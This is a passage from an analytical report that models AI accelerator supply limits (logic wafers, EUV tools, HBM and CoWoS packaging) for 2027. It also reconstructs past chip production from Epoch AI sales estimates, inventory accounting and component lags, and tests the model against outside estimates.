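Three of the five changes make HBM the limit, and none of the three is far-fetched. SK Hynix plans to expand its total memory capacity by about 15% a year. If HBM grew only that fast across the industry, the limits set by memory and logic would be almost equal. Packaging is much further from becoming the limit. At 12 Rubins per wafer, it could support about 42 GW even if TSMC added no CoWoS capacity in 2027.

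The example's packaging ceiling is 40% above its logic ceiling, which is suspicious because Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC avoids building more CoWoS than its logic can fill. The assumed ratio of chips to N3 wafers may be wrong. According to Tiger Brokers' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of CoWoS capacity in November 2025 from 100,000 to at least 120,000–130,000 wafers per month, after TSMC decided to add 20,000 N3 wafers per month. If the N3 decision explains the whole revision, each N3 wafer needs 1 to 1.5 CoWoS wafers, but the example uses 0.54.

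At 12 Rubins per CoWoS wafer, Morgan Stanley's ratio corresponds to about 12 to 18 Rubins per N3 wafer. The example's figure is 6.4, because its N3 wafers also supply the processors and network chips in each system. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on TSMC's July 2026 call that the company works with customers to balance the supply of these chips, so some allowance for them is right. But if the true average were 12 Rubins per N3 wafer, logic could support about 72 GW and HBM would limit output to 43.5 GW. Better data on this average would improve the model more than another capacity forecast.

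The global totals also hide shortages at individual companies. Creative Strategies estimates that Nvidia secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of TSMC's output. In September, Chen reported that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more N3 capacity. Suppose Amazon has enough N3 wafers for 5 GW of chips but enough packaging for only 4 GW, while Nvidia has 2 GW of packaging to spare. The global model shows no packaging shortage, but Amazon can't finish 1 GW of its chips unless TSMC moves packaging capacity from Nvidia. Modelling a separate packaging limit for each large designer would reveal this shortage, but there are few public figures for setting those limits.

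### Chips finished in 2027

The components made in 2027 could support 38 GW, but many of the chips would be finished in 2028. If a wafer takes six months to become a finished accelerator, chips finished in 2027 use wafers that TSMC starts between July 2026 and June 2027.

1. N3 starts rise from 150,000 a month in July 2026 to 180,000 in October and stay there until the end of the year. That gives about 1.04 million wafers.
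2. AI takes about 60% of them, or 0.62 million.
3. In the first half of 2027, TSMC starts 1.17 million wafers and AI takes 86%, or 1.01 million.
4. The total of 1.63 million wafers is enough for about 30 GW.

A forecast that ignored this delay would be about a quarter too high. The 30 GW figure may be slightly low, because in late 2026 AI's share of N3 was probably already above its average for the year. HBM and packaging enter the process later, so the delay lowers their ceilings less, and logic remains the limit.

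### How long each stage takes to expand

When demand rises suddenly, the lead time of each investment determines how long its stage can remain the limit.

| Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Packaging equipment | 7–9 months for delivery, then installation and testing |
| An EUV tool that ASML has already built | About 6 months from shipment to first wafers (assumed) |
| EUV tools beyond ASML's current plans | About 2 years, then installation (estimate) |
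| A memory fab with a new cleanroom | About 2 years |
| A new logic factory | 2–3 years to build, then 1–2 years to reach full output |

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware put the lead time for packaging equipment at eight months, in the middle of the range Chen reported in July. The estimate for extra EUV tools is based on ASML's planning, since in mid-2026 the company was still deciding how many to make in 2028.

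According to Focus Taiwan, Wei said in April 2026 that a new fab needs one to two years after construction to begin mass production. SemiWiki instead quotes him as saying it takes that long "to ramp it up", which means some wafers appear earlier. The quotation is better evidence, so a model should increase output gradually after construction instead of waiting three to five years for the first wafer.

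Some projects look faster. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC's newest N3 fab is due to start production only 15 to 20 months after its announcement. TSMC may have started preparing earlier, though. Companies can also save time by buying an existing building, as Patel says Micron did when it bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that made older kinds of chip.

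### How a surge in demand moves the limit

A small simulation shows how these lead times affect output. Demand doubles from 100 to 200 and stays there, and every supplier orders more equipment immediately. All the numbers are illustrative:

- Packaging starts at 100 and adds 50 every six months from year 1.
- Cleanrooms start with room for 120 and add 50 every six months from year 2.5.
- EUV tools start with capacity for 140 and add 20 every six months from year 3.
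- No stage expands beyond 200.

| Years after the surge | Packaging | Cleanrooms | EUV | Output | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 100 | Packaging |
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 140 | 120 | Cleanrooms |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 140 | 120 | Cleanrooms |
| 2.5 | 200 | 170 | 140 | 140 | EUV |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 160 | 160 | EUV |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | None |

Packaging is the first stage to limit chip output, and also the first to stop limiting it. Doubling packaging capacity raises output by only 20%, because cleanrooms then become the limit for a year and a half. The current shortage therefore does not reliably indicate which stage will be short in three years.

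The real sequence has been similar. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Patel expects cleanrooms to be the main limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027, and EUV tools by 2028 or 2029. But real demand has kept rising, so a stage that had caught up can fall behind again, as renewed complaints about packaging in mid-2026 suggest.

The simulation optimistically assumes that suppliers believe the surge will last. Wei said in July that he trusts each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several companies may be planning to win the same business, so adding up their orders would overstate demand. TSMC also checks how quickly its customers' data centres are being built, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

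This caution is reasonable for each supplier, but it loses more production at the stages that take longest to expand. If the makers of EUV tools wait a year before expanding, their first extra capacity arrives in year 4 and output doesn't reach 200 until year 5. The loss equals 60% of a full year's output before the surge. If packaging suppliers wait six months, output stays at 100 for another six months, a loss of only 10%.

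### The probability that each stage is the limit

A modeller can estimate how likely each stage is to be the limit by solving the model for thousands of random draws of the inputs instead of a single set. The probability for each stage is the share of draws in which it has the lowest ceiling.

A simpler version gives one input per stage three possible values. The low and high values each have a 25% chance, and the middle one has a 50% chance. There are then only 81 combinations, so a spreadsheet can calculate the probabilities exactly. All the ranges below are assumptions:

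| Uncertain input | Low | Middle | High | Ceilings, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers for AI | 1.8 million | 2.09 million | 2.4 million | 32.7 / 38.0 / 43.6 |
| Speed of newer EUV tools, wafers an hour | 75 | 107 | 120 | 33.9 / 42.5 / 46.0 |
| HBM growth in 2027 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 36.8 / 43.5 / 50.2 |
| Rubins per CoWoS wafer | 9 | 12 | 16 | 39.9 / 53.2 / 71.0 |

If the four inputs vary independently, logic is the limit in 54% of cases, EUV in 26%, HBM in 16% and packaging in 4%. Average output is about 36 GW, slightly below the 38 GW calculated from the middle values, because one weak stage is enough to reduce the total. A small addition of N3 wafers raises output only when logic is the limit, so its average effect is 54% of its shadow price in the main example.

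These probabilities depend on the model's ranges and structure. The model fixes N3 wafers per gigawatt at 55,000, for instance, and using a wide range instead would make HBM a more likely limit. The 4% probability for packaging is also too low for an individual designer that has failed to secure enough CoWoS.

### Why the inputs should not vary independently

Epoch AI draws each parameter independently when it estimates how much of each component the main AI chips used in a past year. Assuming independence matters less in that estimate because Epoch AI compares demand with one component's supply at a time. It matters more when a model takes the lowest of several supply ceilings, because the result can change greatly depending on whether the ceilings vary together.

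AI investment raises several of these supplies together. TSMC projects that demand for AI accelerator wafers will grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce. That is about 82% a year, close to the growth of over 80% a year that TSMC forecasts for CoWoS up to 2027. If N3 wafer supply is much higher than expected in a given year, packaging supply will probably be higher too.

The extreme case is one in which all four inputs are low together, in the middle together or high together:

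| Result | Independent inputs | Inputs that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Logic is the limit | 54% | 100% |
| EUV is the limit | 26% | 0% |
| HBM is the limit | 16% | 0% |
| Packaging is the limit | 4% | 0% |
| Average output | 36 GW | 38 GW |
| Chance of less than 35 GW | 44% | 25% |
| Chance of more than 40 GW | 11% | 25% |

Logic is the limiting stage in all three cases because it has the lowest ceiling. Independent sampling understates the probability of high output, because high output then requires four separate favourable draws instead of one.

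Some inputs move in opposite directions. If ASML has a fixed number of tools, the memory makers get fewer when TSMC gets more. If a high logic ceiling always came with a low HBM ceiling, and a low logic ceiling with a high HBM ceiling, a model with only those two stages would give an output of 36.8, 38.0 or 32.7 GW. Output could never exceed 38 GW, even though the logic ceiling has a 25% chance of reaching 43.6 GW and the HBM ceiling has a 75% chance of reaching at least 43.5 GW.

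A better method is to draw the shared causes first. One draw sets the overall level of AI investment, which raises or lowers every stage. A second draw divides the new EUV tools between logic and memory. The modeller then estimates TSMC's packaging from its expected logic supply, with a smaller random error for late equipment. The strength of these links is a guess, so the modeller should report the probabilities for weak and strong links side by side.

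### Common errors

**A model can mistakenly count a yield loss twice.** The 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt already allow for dies that fail, so applying a 65% die yield again would cut the logic ceiling from 38 GW to 25 GW. The same mistake with HBM can change which stage appears to be the limit. The example counts finished HBM, so multiplying by an 80% stack yield would lower its ceiling from 43.5 GW to 35 GW and make memory look scarcer than logic. Modellers can prevent this by noting beside each input which losses it already includes.

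**Confusing the stock of EUV tools with the flow of passes per year.** By the end of 2027 fabs will have received about 425 tools, but those tools will have provided only about 343 tool-years during 2027. Using 425 would raise the EUV ceiling from 42.5 GW to 77 GW. The opposite mistake is to count only the tools delivered that year and ignore the hundreds already working. A third mistake is to add the whole installed base to capacity again every year, when only new tools and upgrades increase annual output.

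**Assuming that AI gets all the capacity** overstates some stages' ceilings much more than others. Giving AI every N3 wafer in 2027 raises the logic ceiling only from 38 GW to 44 GW, because AI already gets most of them. Giving it every EUV pass raises the EUV ceiling from 42.5 GW to 110 GW, which would hide any shortage of tools.

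## Reconstructing what was actually produced

Judging a supply model requires knowing how many AI chips the industry actually made. Nobody publishes that number, so modellers have to estimate it from revenue, inventories and occasional remarks by executives.

In any quarter, designers sell some chips, suppliers finish others that nobody has bought yet, and factories use wafers and memory on chips that are still incomplete. While output is growing, treating sales as production therefore underestimates how much the supply chain made.

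### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is an open database of estimated sales by chip type and quarter. For Nvidia and AMD, the basic calculation is:

**Chips of one type = AI chip revenue × that type's share ÷ its average price**

Nvidia reports quarterly revenue for Compute, the part of its data centre business that excludes networking. This came to $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI removes 1–5% for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip types using what Nvidia told investors about its sales. To estimate unit sales, it then divides each type's revenue by a price estimated from press and analyst reports.

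For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the quarter to January 2025. At Epoch AI's price of $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, the first high-volume Blackwell chip, that revenue corresponds to between 262,000 and 333,000 chips.

The price range is wide partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs alone and others in complete servers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of 72 B200s costs $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other server makers when they assemble the rack, so the rack price is too high to use in the formula.

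### Where the split between generations is guesswork

Jensen Huang's sales figures allow a check on the Nvidia estimates. They cover sales up to October 2025 and leave out China.

| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Huang's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Total | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

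The total is very close only because the two errors offset each other. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, since its figures imply about $126 billion and Huang said $100 billion. Moving $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper count to about 4 million and close half of the Blackwell gap. The rest could be explained if Epoch AI's assumed Blackwell prices are slightly too high.

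The Hopper match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang's figure helped to set the estimate and so can't fully test it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which returned the count to nearly what it had been before the fix.

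An error in the split between chip generations matters for a supply model because each generation uses different parts. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, $10 billion buys about 390,000 H200s with 55 million gigabytes of HBM, or about 230,000 B300s with 67 million gigabytes. Assigning the money to the wrong chip would change the chip count and the memory estimate in opposite directions.

Nvidia does not report H100 and H200 sales separately, so Epoch AI assumes that the H200's share of these sales rose along an S-shaped curve, and gives more weight to curves that fit six pieces of evidence. Some of this evidence is imprecise. For example, TrendForce wrote that the H200's share remained "limited" in the third quarter of 2024, which Epoch AI took to mean about 25%.

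Epoch AI also infers that 2 million H200s were produced, of which 1.3 million had shipped and 700,000 were in stock. It bases the total on a US rule that caps exports to China at half of cumulative US sales, and a report that those exports could reach 1 million. Read literally, however, the rule and the report would imply 2 million chips sold in the United States, not counting unsold stock.

Estimates for AMD depend even more on judgement because the company reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips and ordinary server processors as one figure, though it disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up 25–40% of AMD's $3.24 billion in data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025. The top of that range is 60% above the bottom, even before accounting for uncertainty about chip prices.

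Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so the estimate starts from Broadcom's accounts. For 2025, the calculation is:

1. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors.
2. About 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips.
3. Google accounted for about 90% of the accelerator revenue, or roughly $12 billion.
4. Dividing by the average price of a TPU gives the number of chips.

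Broadcom does not publish TPU prices, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins of 50–65% plausible, and the same revenue corresponds to 43% more chips at a 50% margin than at 65%.

The mix of TPU versions has a larger effect. Epoch AI's median price is $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the v7, so $1 billion buys about 244,000 v6e chips or 83,000 v7 chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix and margins after advice from experts. The revision raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

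For most of the database's 90% ranges, the top is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal period, which dates some chips too early when sales are rising.

### Moving components to the quarter that used them

A chip sold in July draws on the spring's supply of wafers, memory and packaging, so a modeller comparing sales with supply has to move each component back in time. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale, and that HBM and packaging are used about eight weeks before it.

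A quarter has 13 weeks. If sales are spread evenly, the chips sold in the first 10 weeks used logic from the previous quarter, and those sold in the last three weeks used logic from the same quarter. This gives the split of 10/13 and 3/13. For HBM and packaging, a lag of eight weeks would give 8/13, or 62%, which Epoch AI rounds up to two-thirds.

**Logic used in a quarter = 3/13 × chips sold that quarter + 10/13 × chips sold the next quarter**

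**HBM and packaging used = 1/3 × chips sold that quarter + 2/3 × chips sold the next quarter**

Josh You estimates that 800,000 Google TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% from the second quarter. That implies about 485,000 shipped in the second quarter.

| Component | For chips shipped in Q2 | For chips shipped in Q3 | Total used in Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 112,000 | 615,000 | 727,000 |
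| HBM and packaging | 162,000 | 533,000 | 695,000 |

The supply chain used enough logic for 727,000 TPUs in a quarter when Broadcom shipped 485,000. A modeller who used shipments alone would have underestimated logic use by a third. Ideally, the calculation would be separate for each TPU version, because Google was moving to more powerful chips and the third-quarter TPUs needed different parts on average.

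The lags are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 8 to 16 for HBM and 6 to 10 for packaging. If memory makers delivered the HBM 13 weeks before shipment, all the memory for the third quarter's TPUs would be counted in the second quarter. The second quarter's HBM use would then be enough for 800,000 chips instead of 695,000.

The two components also have different starting points. Epoch AI counts logic when TSMC completes a wafer, because it estimates logic supply from TSMC's revenue for shipped wafers. It counts packaging when a chip enters the packaging line, because published CoWoS figures measure the line's capacity. A model like the 2027 example, which counts wafers when production starts, needs a longer lag to include the time in the fab.

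The gap between sales and production is especially clear for new products. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. But a Rubin sold in mid-August would have used a logic wafer that TSMC finished in early June. A count based on sales up to July would show no Rubin production.

### What Nvidia's inventory contains

To estimate production in a given quarter, the formulas need the next quarter's sales, which are not yet available for the most recent quarter. Epoch AI estimated component use in the fourth quarter of 2025 before Nvidia's sales for early 2026 were fully known. It substituted Nvidia's January 2026 inventory, assuming that most of the unfinished and unsold chips would reach customers within about three months.

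Nvidia's inventory covers all its products, so the first step is to estimate how much of it belongs to AI GPUs. Epoch AI uses AI GPUs' share of Nvidia's revenue, which is 70–80%. The table uses the midpoint of that range.

| Category | Total | GPU part at 75% | Components already used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $2.85 billion | Some HBM |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $6.6 billion | Logic in every chip, HBM and packaging in about 70% |
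| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.6 billion | Logic, HBM and packaging |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $16.05 billion | |

The next step is to convert dollars into chips by dividing by the cost of a chip's parts, because accounting rules require Nvidia to record inventory at the cost of making it. Epoch AI estimates that a B200's parts cost about $6,400. The B300 has 96 gigabytes more HBM, which adds about $1,440 at $15 per gigabyte. A mix of three B300s to one B200 therefore averages about $7,500 per chip.

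**Finished goods.** About 700,000 of the finished chips were H200s. At $3,480 each, they account for $2.4 billion of the $6.6 billion in finished GPUs. The remaining $4.2 billion is enough for about 555,000 Blackwell chips. This estimate depends heavily on the GPU share of finished goods, and would rise to about 850,000 if all $8.8 billion were GPUs.

A chip counts as work in process once Nvidia receives its logic dies, and it spends most of this stage in packaging, assembly and final tests. Epoch AI therefore estimates that about 70% of these chips have already reached packaging.

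That 70% refers to chips, so applying it to the dollar value would be a serious mistake. A pair of dies costs only about $830 before packaging, compared with $7,500 for a complete chip. If 30% of the $6.6 billion were unpackaged dies, Nvidia would have had enough of them for 2.4 million chips. The correct calculation uses the average cost of the mix:

1. 70% × $7,500 + 30% × $830 = about $5,500 per chip.
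2. $6.6 billion ÷ $5,500 = about 1.2 million chips.
3. About 840,000 of these had reached packaging, and 360,000 had used only logic.

Epoch AI's range for the share of chips in inventory that are in packaging is 55–82%. Across that range, the number of packaged chips rises only from about 810,000 to 860,000, because those chips hold nearly all the inventory's value. The number with only logic falls much more, from 660,000 to 190,000. The inventory figures are therefore better evidence of HBM and packaging use than of logic use.

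Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up 30–70% of the GPU part of Nvidia's raw materials. At 50%, Nvidia would have held about $1.4 billion of HBM that had not yet entered packaging, and so had used no logic or packaging capacity. This is about 95 million gigabytes, enough for 330,000 B300s.

Adding these together gives the number of chips' worth of each component in Nvidia's inventory:

| Part of inventory | Logic | HBM | Packaging |
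|---|---|---|---|
| Finished H200s | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Finished Blackwells | 555,000 | 555,000 | 555,000 |
| Unfinished chips in packaging | 840,000 | 840,000 | 840,000 |
| Unfinished chips with logic only | 360,000 | 0 | 0 |
| HBM in raw materials | 0 | 330,000 | 0 |
| Total | 2.46 million | 2.43 million | 2.10 million |

Only about 1.26 million chips were finished, although dividing $21.4 billion by $7,500 gives 2.85 million. Predictions of finished chips should be modelled on the 1.26 million alone, but modelling component use requires all five rows.

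Epoch AI also assigns each row to a period. It puts all the work in process in the fourth quarter of 2025, and splits the HBM in raw materials between the third quarter (30%) and the fourth (70%). This slightly overstates use in the fourth quarter, because Nvidia's fiscal year ended almost four weeks into 2026 and some of the parts arrived in January.

Epoch AI leaves out AMD's work in process to avoid counting the same chips twice. AMD's sales for the first quarter of 2026 were available, and the lag formulas already trace those chips back to the parts they used in 2025. Those sales include most of the chips that were unfinished in December. Epoch AI adds only the HBM in raw materials and the finished chips that AMD still had not sold by the end of March. These are hard to count because Instinct could account for anywhere from 15% to 70% of AMD's inventory.

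### Chips that Nvidia made but did not sell

Export controls can keep finished chips out of sales figures for months, or permanently. After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory that it did not expect to sell. Epoch AI divided this amount by the cost of an H20's parts to estimate that the inventory held 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 each. Dividing by the selling price of roughly $11,400 would have given only 167,000 chips.

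Press and analyst reports also put the number at 600,000 to 700,000. This supports Epoch AI's estimates of parts costs, which it uses for all of Nvidia's inventory. The support would be weaker if the analysts got their number by dividing the same write-down by a similar cost.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's suppliers finished 31% of these chips in March 2025, more than in any other month. If the suppliers used the components two months before finishing the chips, the 47% finished from December to February, about 305,000 of 650,000, would have used components from the last quarter of 2024. The other 345,000 would have used components from the first quarter of 2025, even though the write-down came in April.

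Chips can also appear in sales figures after being written down. AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X chips, which were designed for China, and reversed $360 million of the write-down when it sold some of them in late 2025. Epoch AI had already counted the whole batch as production, so it excluded the later sales from its count.

The H200 case is different because Nvidia expected to sell the chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers if the US approved the exports. These are the H200s in the inventory table. Treating them all as fourth-quarter production would be wrong because by then Nvidia was mainly making Blackwell.

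Epoch AI instead assumes that suppliers finished 15% of them in the first quarter of 2025, 22% in the second, 45% in the third and 18% in the fourth. On this schedule, about 315,000 were finished in the third quarter and only 126,000 in the fourth. The percentages are guesses based on when the H200 was selling strongly and when Blackwell replaced it.

### Why Google and Amazon need another method

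Google's and Amazon's accounts cannot be used to estimate unsold chips, because the outside companies that arrange manufacturing hold the stock. Broadcom does this for Google, and Amazon's partners include Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI therefore projects Google's and Amazon's chip volumes for early 2026 and works backwards to the parts used in 2025.

Amazon said in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were already running. Epoch AI takes 1.4 million as the total delivered by the end of 2025, and suggests a margin of error of about 10%.

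Epoch AI's earlier, much higher estimate started from two Amazon sites with about 1 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were at those sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. The uncertainty in the two guesses compounded, giving a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The figure Amazon disclosed is at the bottom of that range, so a count of chips in known data centres is more useful as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

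Epoch AI spreads the total over time using analysts' estimates of how quickly production grew. This gives 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 chips in the four quarters of 2025, and a projection of 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. HBM and packaging use in the fourth quarter is then:

**1/3 × 335,000 + 2/3 × 390,000 = about 372,000 chips' worth**

The projected quarter supplies 70% of that result. Epoch AI gives the projection a range of 30% either way, which changes the fourth-quarter estimate by 21% but the estimate for all of 2025 by only 6%, because sales already known account for most of the year.

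Epoch AI estimates Google's TPU volumes from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. It removes 40% for networking and assumes that TPUs make up 85% of the rest, which leaves $5.46 billion. After conversion to calendar quarters, the model gives 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000. Later figures from You imply about 485,000 in the second quarter, so the central estimate looks reasonable.

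These estimates of both companies' component use are probably too low. The projections cover chips that customers receive in the following quarter, but not memory that the partners bought further ahead. Epoch AI thinks this matters most for HBM because both companies were increasing production quickly.

Nvidia's inventory gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. The $1.4 billion of HBM in its raw materials was about 6% of the HBM it used in 2025. If Google's and Amazon's partners held the same proportion, the two companies' combined HBM use would be about $0.3 billion higher. That is less than 1% of the world market, so the missing memory affects estimates for the two companies more than the global total. But the partners may have held more if they expected a shortage.

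Epoch AI's February 2026 estimates for Amazon also leave out Trainium3, which had only just launched. A year earlier, Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025. If that forecast was right, including them would raise Amazon's total for the year by about a sixth.

### Bringing the record up to date

Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an update to the sales database on 24 November 2026. The estimates of component use cover only 2024 and 2025, so a modeller has to apply the lags and inventory adjustments to later sales.

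Nvidia has now reported its sales for early 2026, which can also improve the estimates for late 2025. A modeller can put these sales into the lag formulas and drop most of the January inventory, as Epoch AI did for AMD. Only stock that remained unsold for longer would need a separate entry. The same problem will return at the end of 2026, when the next quarter's sales are unknown.

Recent sales figures may make production growth look slower than it is. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI says signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. During such a lull, factories can be making the new chip while sales still consist entirely of the old one.

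TPU production is likely to become harder to estimate. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. As those projects grow, Google's share of Broadcom's accelerator revenue will be less certain. Some TPUs will also go to outside customers such as Anthropic, which may pay a different price from Google, so a single average price will no longer be enough to convert Broadcom's revenue into a chip count.

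## Testing the model against the production record

A modeller can compare rough estimates of what chip designers used with separate estimates of what suppliers could make. Use should not exceed supply, any gap should have an explanation, and analysts who count in other ways should get similar numbers. Predicting a past year using only what people knew before it began is a harder test. The published figures for 2024 and 2025 are good enough to try all of these tests.

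### Does use stay within supply?

Epoch AI divides the components used by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by total supply, with lags and inventory already taken into account.

| Period | Share of TSMC's CoWoS | CoWoS wafers used | Share of world HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1–Q3 2024 | – | – | 64–68% |
| Q4 2024 | 98% | – | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 123,500 | 85% |
| Q2 2025 | 83% | 123,700 | about 87% (Q2 and Q3 together) |
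| Q3 2025 | 86% | 148,800 | see Q2 |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 166,300 | 97% |
| All of 2025 | 87% | 562,000 | 90% |

The wafer counts are Epoch AI's shares multiplied by the straight-line capacity from the packaging estimates. The HBM figure for mid-2025 is the annual total minus the first and last quarters. The four designers used about 7% of 3 nm and 5 nm logic wafers in 2024 and 10% in 2025.

No share exceeds 100%, but CoWoS reaches 99% in the first quarter of 2025. If TSMC's capacity was at the low end of the range, 116,000 wafers, the four designers would have used 106% of it. The 99% figure is probably too high as well, because other companies also buy CoWoS. In *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, Nenni expected Intel to take 2% in 2025 and small customers another 3%. Either TSMC had more capacity that quarter than the straight-line estimate, or some of the wafers belong in a different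 quarter.

The annual totals are more reliable. In Epoch AI's simulations, the chance that use exceeded supply over all of 2025 is about 0% for CoWoS and 5% for HBM.

This test catches only errors that make use too high or supply too low. If Epoch AI had missed a fifth of the chips, every share in the table would still look reasonable. The CoWoS total also leaves out other packaging companies. DIGITIMES expected ASE and Amkor to have capacity for 17,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025. Adding that to TSMC's capacity would reduce the fourth-quarter share from 84% to about 67%, although much of the added capacity may not have suited the largest AI chips.

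An earlier Epoch AI analysis gives slightly different shares for the four designers in 2025, at over 90% of CoWoS and about 12% of logic. Most of the difference comes from the supply figures, since the 12% is about 400,000 logic wafers and the later 10% is about 380,000. In the earlier analysis, Epoch AI assumed that logic wafers are finished 16 weeks before a chip ships instead of 10, so it compared 2025's chips with wafer production from an earlier period, when TSMC made fewer wafers. A modeller who quotes one of these percentages should therefore quote the supply total with it.

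### Do the leftovers match real events?

Epoch AI's HBM residual, the supply not assigned to the four designers, was 36% of the market, or about $2.65 billion, in the fourth quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's explorer page gives 38%. The residual fell to 15%, or about $940 million, in the next quarter.

Chinese stockpiling is the likely explanation. The US government announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that the 7 million stacks Samsung shipped between those dates were part of a total of 11.4 million. Epoch AI converts the 7 million into dollars:

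1. 7 million stacks × 16 gigabytes = 112 million gigabytes.
2. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion.
3. That is 51–63% of the residual.

Epoch AI assumes 16-gigabyte stacks because Huawei's Ascend 910B chip has 64 gigabytes of memory in four stacks. If the stacks held 24 gigabytes each, they would have cost $2.0 to $2.5 billion, which would explain most of the residual.

Other evidence shows the stockpiling happened. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more Samsung chips since early that year. One of its sources said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Samsung's HBM revenue then grew 1.9-fold in the fourth quarter, according to The Korea Times (2025). TrendForce cites a report by the think tank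 CSIS that Huawei held enough HBM for a year's production, much of it possibly bought from Samsung before the controls.

The size of the December rush is less certain. The residual was 32–36% of the market throughout 2024, so its share barely moved. Its dollar value rose by about $1 billion between the third and fourth quarters, less than the $1.3 to $1.7 billion that the December shipments alone should have added. Samsung would also have had to ship more than two and a half times as much memory in one month as Micron made in an average month of 2025, so much of it must have come from stock. Epoch AI estimates HBM supply from revenue, so memory that Samsung made earlier in 2024 would count as fourth-quarter supply.

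The CoWoS residual also has a plausible explanation in the US restriction on Nvidia's H20. In the second quarter of 2025 the four designers left about 25,000 wafers of capacity unused, compared with about 1,000 in the first. The restriction came in April, when Nvidia was selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter. At 28 packages per wafer, those chips would have needed about 13,000 wafers, or about half of the unused capacity. The H20 uses CoWoS-S, which fits reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed scarce.

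### Do outside estimates agree?

Epoch AI compares its CoWoS figures with those of the bank JP Morgan and a research firm, Global Semi Research.

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | Outside estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | −3% |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | +9% |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) | −27% |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | +6% |
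| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan) | −16% |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) | +1% |

The match is good for Nvidia and AMD. JP Morgan's figures for Google should be higher, since they cover Broadcom as a whole.

For HBM, Epoch AI uses TrendForce's estimates of each designer's share of the 2025 market by value:

| Designer | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
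| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Total | 90% | 95% |

The totals are close, but TrendForce leaves only half as much memory for everyone else. The gap for Google and Amazon together is three percentage points, or about $1 billion. That is well above the rough estimate of $0.3 billion for uncounted memory at their manufacturing partners, so either the partners held more memory than estimated or Epoch AI undercounted the chips.

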